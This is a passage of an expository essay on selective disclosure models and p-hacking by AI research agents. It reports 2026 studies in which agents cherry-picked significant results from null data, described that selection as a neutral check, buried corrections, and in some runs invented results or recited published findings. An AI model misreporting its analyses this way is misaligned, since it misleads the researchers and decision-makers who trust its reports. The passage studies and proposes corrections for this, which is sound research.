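Their main example has three decisions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Here these are rejection, a limited rollout and full adoption. The team lead rejects the change if its probability of helping is below 1/3, adopts it fully above 2/3 and chooses the limited rollout in between. Every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because proof that the change helps would move her to full adoption.

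With the usual prior of 0.2, the agent's best public test passes every useful change and half of the useless ones. Of 100 proposals, 20 useful and 40 useless changes pass. A change that passes has exactly a 1/3 probability of being useful, and all 60 get a limited rollout, which gives the agent a total payoff of 120. If the agent revealed the truth about every proposal, it would get 20 full adoptions, worth 60.

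Now suppose half of the agents can run one more test in private. After a pass, such an agent can run a perfect test and show the result only if it is good. The lead then receives proof that ten changes are useful. Another 50 changes come with only the first pass, and she rejects them all because only ten of them are useful. Agents that can't run the extra test no longer get their changes rolled out, because she cannot tell them from agents hiding a failure.

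The August version includes a formula for the most the sender can get in a game of this kind. Here the sender gets 105 in the best equilibrium. This requires a stricter public test that passes only 25 of the 80 useless changes. Agents with a spare run then try a second test and get 15 full adoptions. The other 30 passes get a limited rollout.

| Share of agents with a spare run | Best total payoff to the agents |
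| --- | --- |
| None | 120 |
| 10% | 117 |
| Half | 105 |
| Two thirds | 100 |
| 90% | 114 |
| All | 120 |

The agents lose nothing if everyone has the extra run, and they lose the most when the lead is quite unsure who has it. The cost of running a test still matters, because after the original public test, a hidden test could raise the agent's payoff by at most 0.5 on average. If a hidden test cost more than that, the commitment test would survive.

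Dai and colleagues report only the sender's payoffs, but the team lead gains in this example. Under commitment, a pass leaves her indifferent between a limited rollout and rejection, so the test is worth nothing to her. In the best equilibrium at 50%, some results raise the probability to 2/3, where either kind of adoption is strictly better for her than rejection.

### How much uncertainty it takes

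The general theorems compare agents with different capacities. An agent with more runs can copy the strategy of an agent with fewer, add a perfect test at the end and show the outcome only when it helps. In the example, if the average payoff were close to the commitment payoff, the agent with more runs would earn at least 0.1 more per proposal, and the same would hold at each step from one likely capacity to the next. No agent can earn more than 3 per proposal, so 31 sufficiently likely capacities are enough to rule out the commitment payoff, and the table shows that two can be enough.

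The result holds for many other payoffs. Suppose that higher decisions always suit the sender better and that more favourable states always push the receiver towards higher decisions. Then, unless the sender's best public test leads only to credible beliefs, the sender loses some of its commitment payoff under some beliefs about its capacity. A further theorem drops these ordering assumptions but requires a state that the sender would always rather prove than leave uncertain. In the January version, the number of capacities needed for this theorem could depend on the size of the loss, but the August version uses one number for all small losses.

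But the guaranteed loss can be small. It is proportional to the probability of the least likely capacity among those the proof needs, so it shrinks if the lead assigns a small probability to each of thousands of possible capacities. If she is nearly certain of one capacity, the sender can get close to its commitment payoff in some equilibrium.

Uncertainty can also be harmless when the sender has a non-credible belief to exploit. Suppose the lead's four possible decisions are worth 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 to the agent, and the lead moves up to the next decision when the probability that a change is useful reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior is 3/8, there is no informative public test, and two thirds of the agents can run one private test. They use a test that passes every useful change and 60% of useless ones, and they show only passes. A pass raises the probability to 1/2. Silence lowers it only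 to 1/4, because a third of the agents could not run a test. The average payoff is 2.5, the same as with commitment.

These results all concern the sender's best equilibrium. If the capacity has no upper limit, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender reveals the truth in its public experiment. The receiver can then suspect the sender of hiding one more result, however many runs it discloses. In the adopt-or-reject example, the lead could insist on a perfect test, and the agent would get 20 proposals adopted instead of 25. The lead would be better off, since all 20 would be useful.

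### Why Arieli and Stewart reach a more favourable result

Arieli and Stewart remove the public experiment, so the sender has no commitment. The sender can always run at least one experiment, but the receiver doesn't know how many it can run. They find that the sender can still get its commitment payoff if the receiver has a punishing action. A punishing action is a response that some belief would justify and that, whatever the truth, the sender likes no better than any decision in the commitment plan. A sender who always wants the same decision meets this condition automatically, because the receiver can punish it with the decision the sender likes least.

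As when the number of runs is known, the sender repeats one strict experiment and shows the best outcome, but the experiment now has to allow for the average amount of repetition. In the paper's example, the prior is 0.5, the receiver requires 0.75 and the number of runs follows a geometric distribution. With an average of ten runs, the sender uses a test with a false-positive rate of 4.8%, compared with 33% under commitment. A pass taken at face value would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, but after allowing for the hidden runs, the receiver arrives at exactly the required 0.75.

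The sender's payoff matches the commitment payoff only on average across capacities. In the running example, suppose half of the agents can run one test and half can run 10,000. The false-positive rate then has to be about 1 in 75,000. Out of 100 proposals from each group, the small-capacity agents get 20 adopted, virtually all of them useful, and the large-capacity agents get 30 adopted, 10 of them useless. The passes are 80% reliable overall, so the lead accepts them, but those from the large-capacity agents are only 67% reliable. If she could identify these agents, she would reject their passes unless they used a stricter test.

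Some agents may be unable to run any test. Arieli and Stewart show that the sender can then still get the commitment payoff only if, in every state, the share of such agents is no larger than the probability that the commitment plan leads to the sender's worst decision. In the adopt-or-reject example, that plan never leads to the rejection of a useful change, so the sender can't get the commitment payoff if even a few agents have no test. If one agent in ten has no test, at most 22.5 of 100 proposals can succeed.

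In the three-decision example, the two papers disagree because they define equilibrium differently. Suppose the agent unexpectedly shows proof that a change is useful. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which lets the receiver believe anything after a report she did not expect. She could conclude that the change is useless and reject it, and this threat stops the agent from looking for proof. Dai and colleagues require her belief to be consistent with the evidence, so she must accept the proof, and agents with spare runs use them to find it.

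The first version of Arieli and Stewart's paper, from November 2025, used only the weaker definition. The latest version adds a result for receivers who never believe in a state that the evidence rules out. The punishment may then depend on what the sender shows. For example, if a shopper shows a monopolist evidence of how much a product is worth to him, the monopolist can assume the highest value the evidence allows and charge that price. Arieli and Stewart show that this new condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' credibility condition when the sender always wants the same decision. The papers therefore agree about the adopt-or-reject case, and their dispute over the three-decision case is about whether a receiver may disregard proof.

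The stricter definition is more convincing for conclusive evidence, because a team lead who has checked a proof would hardly act as if it were false. But most benchmark results are not conclusive, and Arieli and Stewart point out that the restriction has no effect if every experiment leaves each state at least slightly possible. A lead who gets a surprisingly strong result from an unfamiliar benchmark can reasonably suspect that the agent chose it from many.

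### One reported number and two possible searches

In these models, the sender can design a nearly perfect test, which protects the receiver. She has less protection when each trial has a fixed amount of noise. The following example varies the cost per trial instead of the capacity. It is an inference from the earlier stopping rule, not a result from either paper.

Two kinds of agent measure the gain from a change and report it in standard errors. Each trial costs the first kind 0.1 and the second 0.0001. Searching inflates the first kind's average report by 1.45 standard errors and the second's by 3.62, a difference of about 2.2.

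Suppose the team lead receives a report of 4.0 and has no strong prior view about the size of the effect. She estimates the true gain at 2.55 if she knows that the agent's trials were costly, and at 0.38 if she knows that they were cheap. If both kinds of agent are equally common and she cannot tell them apart, her best estimate is about 1.47, which is off by about 1.1 in either case.

| Share of agents with cheap trials | Amount she subtracts | Typical error of her estimate |
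| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.45 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 1.66 | 0.79 |
| Half | 2.53 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 3.40 | 0.71 |
| All | 3.62 | 0.25 |

With a single honestly reported trial, the receiver would have a typical error of 1.00. Her typical error is larger than that when between about 22% and 74% of agents can run many trials. Her estimate is most accurate when every agent can do so, so the worst errors would come while only some agents can.

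When the two types of agent are equally common, the receiver underrates costly-trial agents by 1.09 standard errors on average and overrates cheap-trial agents by the same amount. After subtracting search costs, a cheap-trial agent ends up 0.83 above the true effect and a costly-trial agent 1.63 below it. Each type keeps the stopping rule it used when the receiver knew its trial cost.

The mistake also matters for adoption. Suppose a useful change has a true effect of 2.49 standard errors and a useless one has none, with the usual prior of 0.2. The agents are still rewarded for the size of the reported gain. A costly-trial agent with a useful change reports 3.94 on average, and a cheap-trial agent with a useless change reports 3.62. If the lead sees a report of 4.0 and knows that trials were costly, the probability that the change is useful is 0.996. If she knows that they were cheap, the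 probability is zero, because an agent with a useful change would have reported at least 5.85. If she can't tell, it is 0.33.

She therefore rejects the report, which would have to be at least 4.83 to reach her threshold of 0.8. Only about 5% of useful changes from costly-trial agents score that high, while nearly all useful changes from cheap-trial agents do. Almost no useless changes pass, but she also rejects nearly half of the useful ones, mostly from the agents that searched least.

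In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) find a similar problem when people differ both in the quality being measured and in their ability to game the measure. As gaming becomes easier or the stakes rise, the measure reveals more about gaming ability and less about quality. *Stakes and Signals* suggests that this doesn't always happen. It compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test as either a low-stakes school assessment or a high-stakes university entrance exam. Higher stakes widened the score gap between rich and poor students but made scores more informative about how students later did at college. The same could happen with agents if the teams with the largest budgets also had the best ideas, though the two-cost example assumes that cost and quality are unrelated.

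### Agents with unknown budgets

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Arieli and Stewart model AI agents, so applying their results to agents requires some inference. The clearest similarity is that the number of trials each user can run may differ greatly. At ten cents an analysis, a user with $10 can run 100 and a user with $10,000 can run 100,000. If the analyses are independent and each user reports the best one, the average inflation is 2.5 standard errors for the first user and about 4.4 for the second. This gap is nearly as large as the one in the two-cost example, though correlation between analyses of the same data would make it smaller.

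A deadline also limits the search less than it used to. If each trial takes an hour and the agent must run them one after another, a report due in 24 hours can draw on at most 24 trials. An agent that can start 1,000 copies could have run 24,000 in the same time, and its report would look the same. Arieli and Stewart's main result holds whether the sender runs its experiments simultaneously or in sequence, so running trials in parallel matters here mainly because it raises the sender's possible capacity and makes that capacity harder for the receiver to guess.

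A real budget also makes it harder for an agent to prove that it has no trials left. In Dai and colleagues' model, a blank experiment uses up one run, just as an informative one does. But an agent's budget is usually in dollars or computing time, and a coin toss uses almost none of it. To show that it has nothing left, an agent with $10,000 would have to waste whatever it had not used on real trials, which makes no sense if acceptance is worth $1,000. Even if the agent did this, the team lead would have to know that the user had no second account. Without a ceiling that she can verify, an agent can't prove that it has stopped by running more trials, although an independent log or compute record might supply the missing number.

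The receiver can still estimate the maximum number of trials of some kinds. If a training run needs the team's whole cluster for two weeks, she knows that the agent cannot have hidden ten such runs since last month. She can then take that run's result almost at face value, even if she doesn't know how many small experiments came before it.

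## What AI agents do when another analysis is almost free

In the models so far, a sender keeps searching as long as another trial is worth its cost. In 2026, several groups tested how AI agents actually behave by giving them a dataset and a request and examining what they reported. Nearly all the trials in these studies are repeated analyses of the same data, which have become the cheapest kind of trial.

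### A compelling finding in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment support programme with 2,000 participants. Each dataset contained nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured six and twelve months after the programme. The programme had no effect on any of them. Under the codebook, the agent had to regress an outcome on participation, but it could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the sample and the control variables. The researchers prompted the agent for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate the team's next study. They also encouraged it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

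An analysis fixed in advance would have been significant in about 5% of the datasets. The agents did far worse.

| Agent | Datasets with a significant headline result | Independent trials that would give the same rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54% | 15 |

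The last column is calculated from the formula for the chance of at least one false positive, 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and is not a count of the tests the agents ran. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus found something significant, they typically reported running between 312 and 378 tests. Most of those tests reused the same participants and related outcomes, and the agents did not always choose the smallest p-value. Hundreds of analyses therefore produced no more false positives than a few dozen independent trials would have.

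That was still enough to make Luna's headline result almost useless as evidence. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect on employment, Luna reported a significant result in every dataset. The team lead would see a significant result 100% of the time if the data contained a real effect and 98% of the time if they didn't, so seeing one would leave her probability of a real effect at about 0.2. Sekeres's model predicts this loss of information when a sender can run many trials and needs only one to pass.

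Simulated data might provoke odd behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test on data from three published economics experiments. They shuffled the treatment labels in two and added a fictitious treatment to the third, so there were no true effects to find. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

If a search is a fixed program, anyone can measure what it tends to find in data with no effect. The page for a tool that tests whether research agents p-hack, hosted on the Python software site PyPI, gives an example. A search through 1,000 defensible analyses of data with no effect produced a best p-value of 0.001. The same search found a p-value at least as low in 64% of 200 new datasets with no effect, so the p-value after accounting for the search was 0.64.

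An agent is harder to test this way because it can react to anything in its files, and simulated data may differ from the original in ways that affect its behavior. Gunsilius and colleagues use parts of the original data instead. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the agent once on the full dataset, and keep its code and the p-value it reports, u.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each one. A subsample is favourable if the code returns a p-value of u or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
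3. Reset the agent, give it the original prompt and one of the subsamples, and let it choose an analysis from scratch. Once it has committed to one, ask it whether its statistical model and null hypothesis match the original ones. Repeat this on many subsamples of both kinds.
4. Calculate a₁, the share of replays on favourable subsamples in which the agent chose the original analysis again, and a₀, the same share for unfavourable subsamples.

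The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

If the true effect is zero, an analysis fixed in advance returns a p-value of u or lower in a share u of all datasets. But the agent reports the analysis for only some of those datasets. How often a reported result would look at least this good by luck is therefore the share of datasets where the p-value is u or lower and the agent reports the analysis, divided by the share where the agent reports it at all.

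If an agent picks the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable data, a₁ and a₀ are equal and the p-value does not change. If the agent never picks the analysis on unfavourable data, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1. Gunsilius and colleagues call the corrected p-value divided by the original one the selection multiplier.

They draw subsamples without replacement because the usual bootstrap draws with replacement, which would put duplicate records in the data, and an agent might react to them. In early experiments, some agents noticed that the codebook gave a different sample size from the data and spent part of their analysis trying to explain why.

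#### How well the correction works

In the simulations with no effects, the correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays per analysis. On the altered data from published experiments, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%, using 240 replays per analysis. In the simulations, Luna chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. Where the multiplier could be estimated, its median was 19. With that multiplier, a reported p-value has to be below about 0.0026 to remain under 0.05 after multiplication.

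The correction also misses some real effects. The following rates are for 240 replays per analysis.

| True effect on employment | Significant in a test fixed in advance | Significant in Luna's report | Significant after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 98% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 88% |

Suppose the team lead starts with a probability of 0.2 and the only possible effect is the smaller one. A significant result from a test fixed in advance would raise her probability to 0.80. A result that survives the correction would raise it to 0.86 at the observed false-positive rate of 2.0%, but that rate comes from only two false positives in 99 datasets. At the nominal rate of 5%, she would reach only 0.71. The correction makes the agent's report informative again, although half of the smaller effects no longer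 count as significant.

#### What it costs and assumes

Gunsilius and colleagues used between 240 and 3,000 replays for each agent analysis they corrected. Rerunning the saved code takes little time, but each replay repeats the whole search, and in some experiments choosing the analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. Using a pilot batch to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five. Even so, if each agent run costs a dollar, correcting one analysis with 640 replays costs $640.

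The method needs data made up of independent units, such as people or whole countries, and a p-value that would have been valid if the agent had fixed the analysis in advance. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately and choose it often enough that it appears again in the replays. In 19 of the 99 simulations with no effects, the analysis did not appear in any replay. Gunsilius and colleagues count such a result as not significant.

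A further assumption is that the agent selects at least as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data. Small subsamples are necessary because the original dataset is unusual: it led the agent to this analysis. The bound on the resulting distortion is

√[(m/2n) × ln(1/ρ)]

Here m/n is the subsample's share of the full data, and ρ is the probability that the agent picks the analysis. If both are one tenth, the bound is 0.34, so in the worst case the chance of any particular choice could be off by 34 percentage points. But a smaller subsample can also hide an effect that would have influenced the agent's choice in the full data. For datasets of ordinary size, the simulations therefore provide the best support for the method, since the theorem describes very large samples.

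The method also assumes that the prompt was fixed before anyone looked at the data. It corrects for the search inside a run but not for a user's selection among runs. If a user runs the agent 50 times and submits the best report, replaying a single run will not reveal that choice. The receiver would have to know about the 50-run procedure and replay all of it.

### Selection in published data

Gunsilius and colleagues had Luna reanalyze survey data on immigration and the welfare state from 154,921 people in 46 countries. A fictitious researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked for the most compelling finding to lead a policy brief. Luna ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. It reported that support for government help to the unemployed was lower where more immigrants lived (p = 0.0123). In its log, it described the other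 regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

The replays suggest that the result influenced Luna's choice of analysis. Luna chose this analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The upper confidence bound is also below 0.05, so the finding remains statistically significant after correction. The sponsor's politics seem to have made little difference. Luna led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns of the pro-immigration request on the full data, and in 11 of 20 runs of an anti-immigration version.

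The second reanalysis used a classic study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They estimated that the increase added 2.30 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.055. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling finding among the justifiable analyses. Luna reported 2.97 employees and a p-value of 0.025, partly because it left managers out of the count.

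Correcting for selection raised Luna's p-value to 0.043, with an upper confidence bound of 0.052. The multiplier was 1.72 for Luna and 1.98 for Sol, the stronger model, so the stronger model was not less selective.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. In its run on the full data, it looked at about 30 results but declined to lead with the smallest p-value because that would overstate the evidence. Sonnet mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, so Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data and repeated the test, but the multiplier was still 1.01. Yet the same model reported a significant result in 74% of the simulated datasets with no effects. Avoiding selective reporting on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid it on another.

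Two other AI models reviewed the replays of Luna's work on the Card and Krueger data and judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. But Luna was 2 to 12.6 times as likely to choose a given employment measure, or a given treatment of restaurant chains, when that option gave the most significant result. A reviewer who checks only whether each choice is reasonable will miss this pattern.

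### When agents correct themselves

Agents often try to correct for having searched through many analyses. Sol counted 26 analyses in its run on the Card and Krueger data and applied Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053.

Holm's method requires a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, including any that the agent would have reported had the data looked different. Sol counted only the tests it happened to run. That number ranged from 6 to 194 when it worked on subsamples, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs on the full data with shuffled treatment labels. The replays reported 129 different analyses, and a valid list would have to include all of them, but multiplying a p-value of 0.027 by just 38 already raises it to 1. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that even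 though Sol's list was too short to be valid, correcting for it meant the finding was no longer statistically significant.

In the simulations with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, and Luna corrected 58%. But none of the four returned a corrected p-value as the headline figure. Depending on the agent, the opening of the report included the corrected value for 7% to 25% of significant findings, and 31% to 85% of the openings contained no concrete reason for doubt.

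The agents therefore differ from the sender in the models, which never reports how many trials it ran. A team lead who reads an agent's whole report will often find a count, and even a rough count lets her judge much better how far to discount the result. If she reads only the headline, she sees what a selective sender would have shown her.

### What the agent is asked to do

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) pressured agents more directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*. According to its PyPI page, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. These models recognised p-hacking when the user asked for it openly, but their refusals offer less protection against a request for a compelling finding, which any honest researcher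 might make and which produced the high rates in the simulations.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied the instruction more gradually. Their five versions of the prompt ranged from sceptical of the hypothesis, through neutral, to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. They gave three questions, with data, to each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Another used a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the third used American election surveys to study television news and political views. The researchers fixed the quantity to be estimated, so the agents could not disagree simply by measuring different things.

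A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and passed 3,303 of 4,946. It rejected 23% of the runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the strongest encouragement to search. Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging prompt on the election data, and by 66 points on the programming trial. The auditor removed many of the more aggressive searches, but it could not remove the effect of agents preferring some defensible analyses over others.

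Bertran and colleagues also found that some agents reported results that didn't come from trials they had run, which models of selective disclosure rule out. In early pilot runs, a faulty setup kept some agents from opening the data, and those agents wrote confident reports with invented results. In the football task, some agents reported the published findings from memory. A receiver who reads only the report therefore can't assume that every number in it came from a real trial.

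#### The same estimates with a different verdict

The instruction can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 independent runs under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the agent that it personally believed the hypothesis, and one told it to look among defensible analyses for results that fitted the hypothesis.

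| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis, out of 20 | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Search for support | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. Under the neutral prompt, an average of 18.7% of a run's estimates were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts. Under the instruction to search, the average was 26.0%, but with 20 runs, that difference could be due to chance.

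Most of the change came from how Claude Code turned estimates into a conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, it quoted a decision rule it had written in advance in 10 of its 20 conclusions. One such rule was that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the instruction to search, it quoted one in only 2 conclusions. Twelve of the 20 plans it wrote under that instruction had no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Claude Code loosened a rule in only three runs.

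This kind of selection needs no further trials, so a higher cost per trial would not prevent it. Disclosing every estimate would not help a team lead who reads only the verdict, because she would have to apply her own rule to the estimates. The result comes from a single research question, and the researchers coded the verdicts by hand, but a change from 2 to 18 out of 20 is too large to be chance.

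### Honest agents and selective users

A user can also run an agent on the same task several times and submit only the report they prefer. Under the neutral prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues found support for the hypothesis in 3 of 20 Codex runs. At that rate, a user who repeated the task ten times would have an 80% chance of getting at least one supportive report. At Claude Code's rate of 2 in 20, the chance would be 65%. The user could submit that report unaltered, and the agent would have done nothing wrong in any run.

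Fully automated research systems could make the same choice on a larger scale. In the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project, AI agents write complete policy evaluation papers from real data without human guidance. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) features a post whose author had an OpenAI model analyze all 651 of the project's papers, partly to find out whether the agents p-hack. Researchers can check such a collection for p-values clustered just below 0.05, but they can't tell how many attempts lie behind a paper unless the system also publishes the abandoned attempts.

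None of the studies described here tests a system that completes many projects and reports only the best. A researcher testing such a system would have to keep every run, let the system choose which to submit, and compare the submitted results with fresh runs of the same analyses. The comparison would directly measure how much selection inflates the results, as fresh votes do on Chatbot Arena.

### Habit, instruction or incentive

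Agents seem to run many analyses out of habit. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code planned about 20 regressions per run but carried out 53, although nothing in the task rewarded the extra ones. In 98% of its runs in the Card and Krueger replays, Luna tried out some analysis before writing any script.

Selective reporting depends more on the request. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code ran its 53 regressions and still concluded in 18 of 20 runs that the hypothesis lacked support. It changed its conclusions when the prompt specified which direction to look in. Gunsilius and colleagues also found high rates of false positives after asking for something compelling, but they made that request in all their agent simulations, so their results can't separate the effect of the prompt from the model's own tendencies. Luna's attempt to restrain itself on the immigration data suggests that a model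 can select results without intending to, or at least without describing it as selection.

There is almost no evidence on whether agents search in response to incentives. None of these studies varied the resources an agent used per trial or what it gained from acceptance. Bertran and colleagues limited every run to 250 messages or 60 minutes, but using the same limit for all runs can't show how agents respond to a tighter one. The studies therefore can't show whether an agent stops when c/U passes a threshold, as the sender in the models does. A direct test would keep the data and prompt fixed while changing the token budget and the reward for a significant result.

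The studies also lack a reader who discounts the results an agent reports. The prompts mention a team or a policy audience, but nobody reads the report, decides whether to accept it and raises the standard for the next one. We therefore do not know whether agents facing a sceptical reader would search harder, give up on weak claims or disclose more.

Agents may bring a standard of their own. Luna's p-values in the Card and Krueger replays cluster just below 0.05, even though Luna was asked for the most compelling result, not one that passed a test. That pattern is typical of the threshold approach to p-hacking, so Luna seems to have treated the conventional threshold as good enough at least some of the time.

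### How soon findings about a model expire

No model appears in more than one of these four studies. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Asher and colleagues Opus 4.6, Alizadeh and colleagues Opus 4.7, and Gunsilius and colleagues mainly the 5.5 generation and competing OpenAI models. When two studies' results differ, the cause could be the model, the prompt or the data.

One comparison does isolate the effect of the model. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents pro- or anti-immigration personas and found that the agents' results tended to match their personas. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts on a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents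 found a significant positive one, close to the original figures. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

The newer models still selected results, since both reported mostly false positives when asked for a compelling finding. But they no longer responded to personas, so a developer who used personas to test for bias would have passed them. Gunsilius and colleagues also cite Queen and Zou (2026), who found that most published findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months.

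The percentages in this section are therefore better treated as evidence of what agents of their time could do than as forecasts for the next release. The replay correction should stay useful for longer because it measures the agent that was used instead of assuming that it behaves like earlier ones. But it requires the same model, tools and settings. Once a provider withdraws the model, a receiver can still rerun the saved code but can no longer find out how the agent came to choose it.

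## Stricter thresholds and longer lists of checks

Replaying an agent takes hundreds of runs and access to the same model. A receiver who can't do this can instead demand a more extreme result before she calls it significant, or demand a larger number of significant results. Either demand also changes how much the sender searches.

### A threshold that allows for the search

A critical value is the number that a test statistic must exceed to count as significant. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, it is 1.64 standard errors. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2023) calculates how high it would have to be to keep false positives at 5% when researchers search for significant results. Researchers run more tests when the critical value is higher, so earlier corrections for p-hacking, which took the number of hidden tests as given, are too weak.

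In their model, a researcher runs one experiment after another and can hide the failures. The researcher completes each experiment with probability q, and otherwise runs out of money, time or stamina first. A significant result is worth more to the researcher than an insignificant one, and trying again has no downside apart from the risk of running out, so the researcher continues until a result is significant or resources run out.

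Let s be the chance that one experiment on a false claim exceeds the critical value. After each experiment the researcher continues with probability q(1 − s), so the expected number of experiments is 1/[1 − q(1 − s)]. The false-positive rate among reported results is s multiplied by that number. Setting this rate equal to the desired level α and solving for s gives

s = α(1 − q)/(1 − αq)

McCloskey and Michaillat estimate q from 16 reviews that followed medical studies from the approval of their protocols. Of 4,563 studies whose fate was known, 14.4% never started. Of those that started and had ended, 6.6% stopped before any analysis. In total, 20% of studies were incomplete, so q is 0.8 and s is about 1%, one fifth of the usual 5% significance level. As a rule of thumb, the critical value rises from 1.64 to 2.33 for a one-sided test and from 1.96 to 2.58 for a two-sided one. At the usual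 threshold, the false-positive rate would be 21%. A 2018 proposal to lower the significance level from 5% to 0.5% would suit a q of 0.9.

This estimate measures how often researchers complete a first study, but the model applies it to every later attempt. That assumption doesn't suit an AI agent, which can almost certainly run a second analysis once it has finished the first. McCloskey and Michaillat say that critical values should rise when technology makes p-hacking easier, and give online surveys as an example. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a similar effect from coding agents, which make it easier to search through specifications and give researchers more freedom to make undisclosed choices.

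The next table shows the formula's results for the running example, in which a useful change has a true effect of 2.49 standard errors and a useless one has a true effect of zero.

| Chance of completing another trial (q) | False positives at the usual threshold | Corrected threshold | Mean trials on a useless change, usual threshold | Mean trials on a useless change, corrected threshold | Useful changes that pass the corrected threshold |
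| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 21% | 2.31 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 87% |
| 90% | 34% | 2.56 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 3.28 | 17 | 95 | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 3.88 | 20 | 950 | 99% |

As q approaches 1, the corrected threshold and the number of trials both go to infinity. At the usual threshold, the search averages at most 20 trials, because a useless change passes one trial in 20. Most of the trials in the last row therefore happen because of the correction.

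The correction still works in that row, because it holds false positives at 5% and nearly every useful change passes. The threshold rises slowly because very large values of normal noise are rare, which is also why inflation rises slowly. But the result depends on that rarity. If a coding error returns an enormous gain in one run in 1,000, as in the earlier case, the false-positive rate under the corrected threshold would be 5.5% instead of 5% with q at 80%, 13% with q at 99%, and 51% with q at 99.9%. As the threshold gets stricter, errors account for a larger share of the results that pass.

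The experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues suggest how high q might be for current agents. A q of about 0.955 reproduces Claude Opus 5.5's false-positive rate of 54% and gives a corrected significance level of 0.24%. A q of about 0.999 reproduces Luna's rate of 98% and gives a level near 0.006%, whereas the median replay correction for Luna implied a level of 0.26%. The formula is stricter because it treats the trials as independent and assumes that the agent searches longer when the threshold is stricter. McCloskey and Michaillat prove that their threshold still keeps false positives at or below the target when results are positively correlated, as they usually are when a researcher drops outliers or tries several regressions on one dataset, but the threshold is then stricter than necessary.

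They also add a cost of doing research to the model and find that the same critical values still control false positives. A high enough threshold can then stop the search altogether. An agent that knows its change is useless gives up once its chance of passing a trial by luck (s) is below the cost of a trial divided by the value of acceptance (c/U). If acceptance is worth $1,000, the agent gives up at a threshold of 2.33 standard errors when a trial costs $10, and at 3.72 when a trial costs ten cents. If the threshold stays below the level at which the agent gives up, raising it only makes the agent run more trials.

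### Asking for more passes

Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres (2026) study a journal that can set both the threshold and the number of significant results it requires. The blogger dyb summarises their working paper in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. In their model, a researcher does not know at first whether an effect is null, moderate or extreme. Each test costs c, and its result is correlated with the previous one. As in Felgenhauer and Schulte's game, the researcher decides after each result whether to continue and can leave any result out of the report.

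Unlike the receiver in most of the earlier models, the journal can announce a rule in advance and keep to it. Sekeres calls the main result a commitment-equilibrium theorem and stresses that the theorem takes the hypothesis and the set of tests as given.

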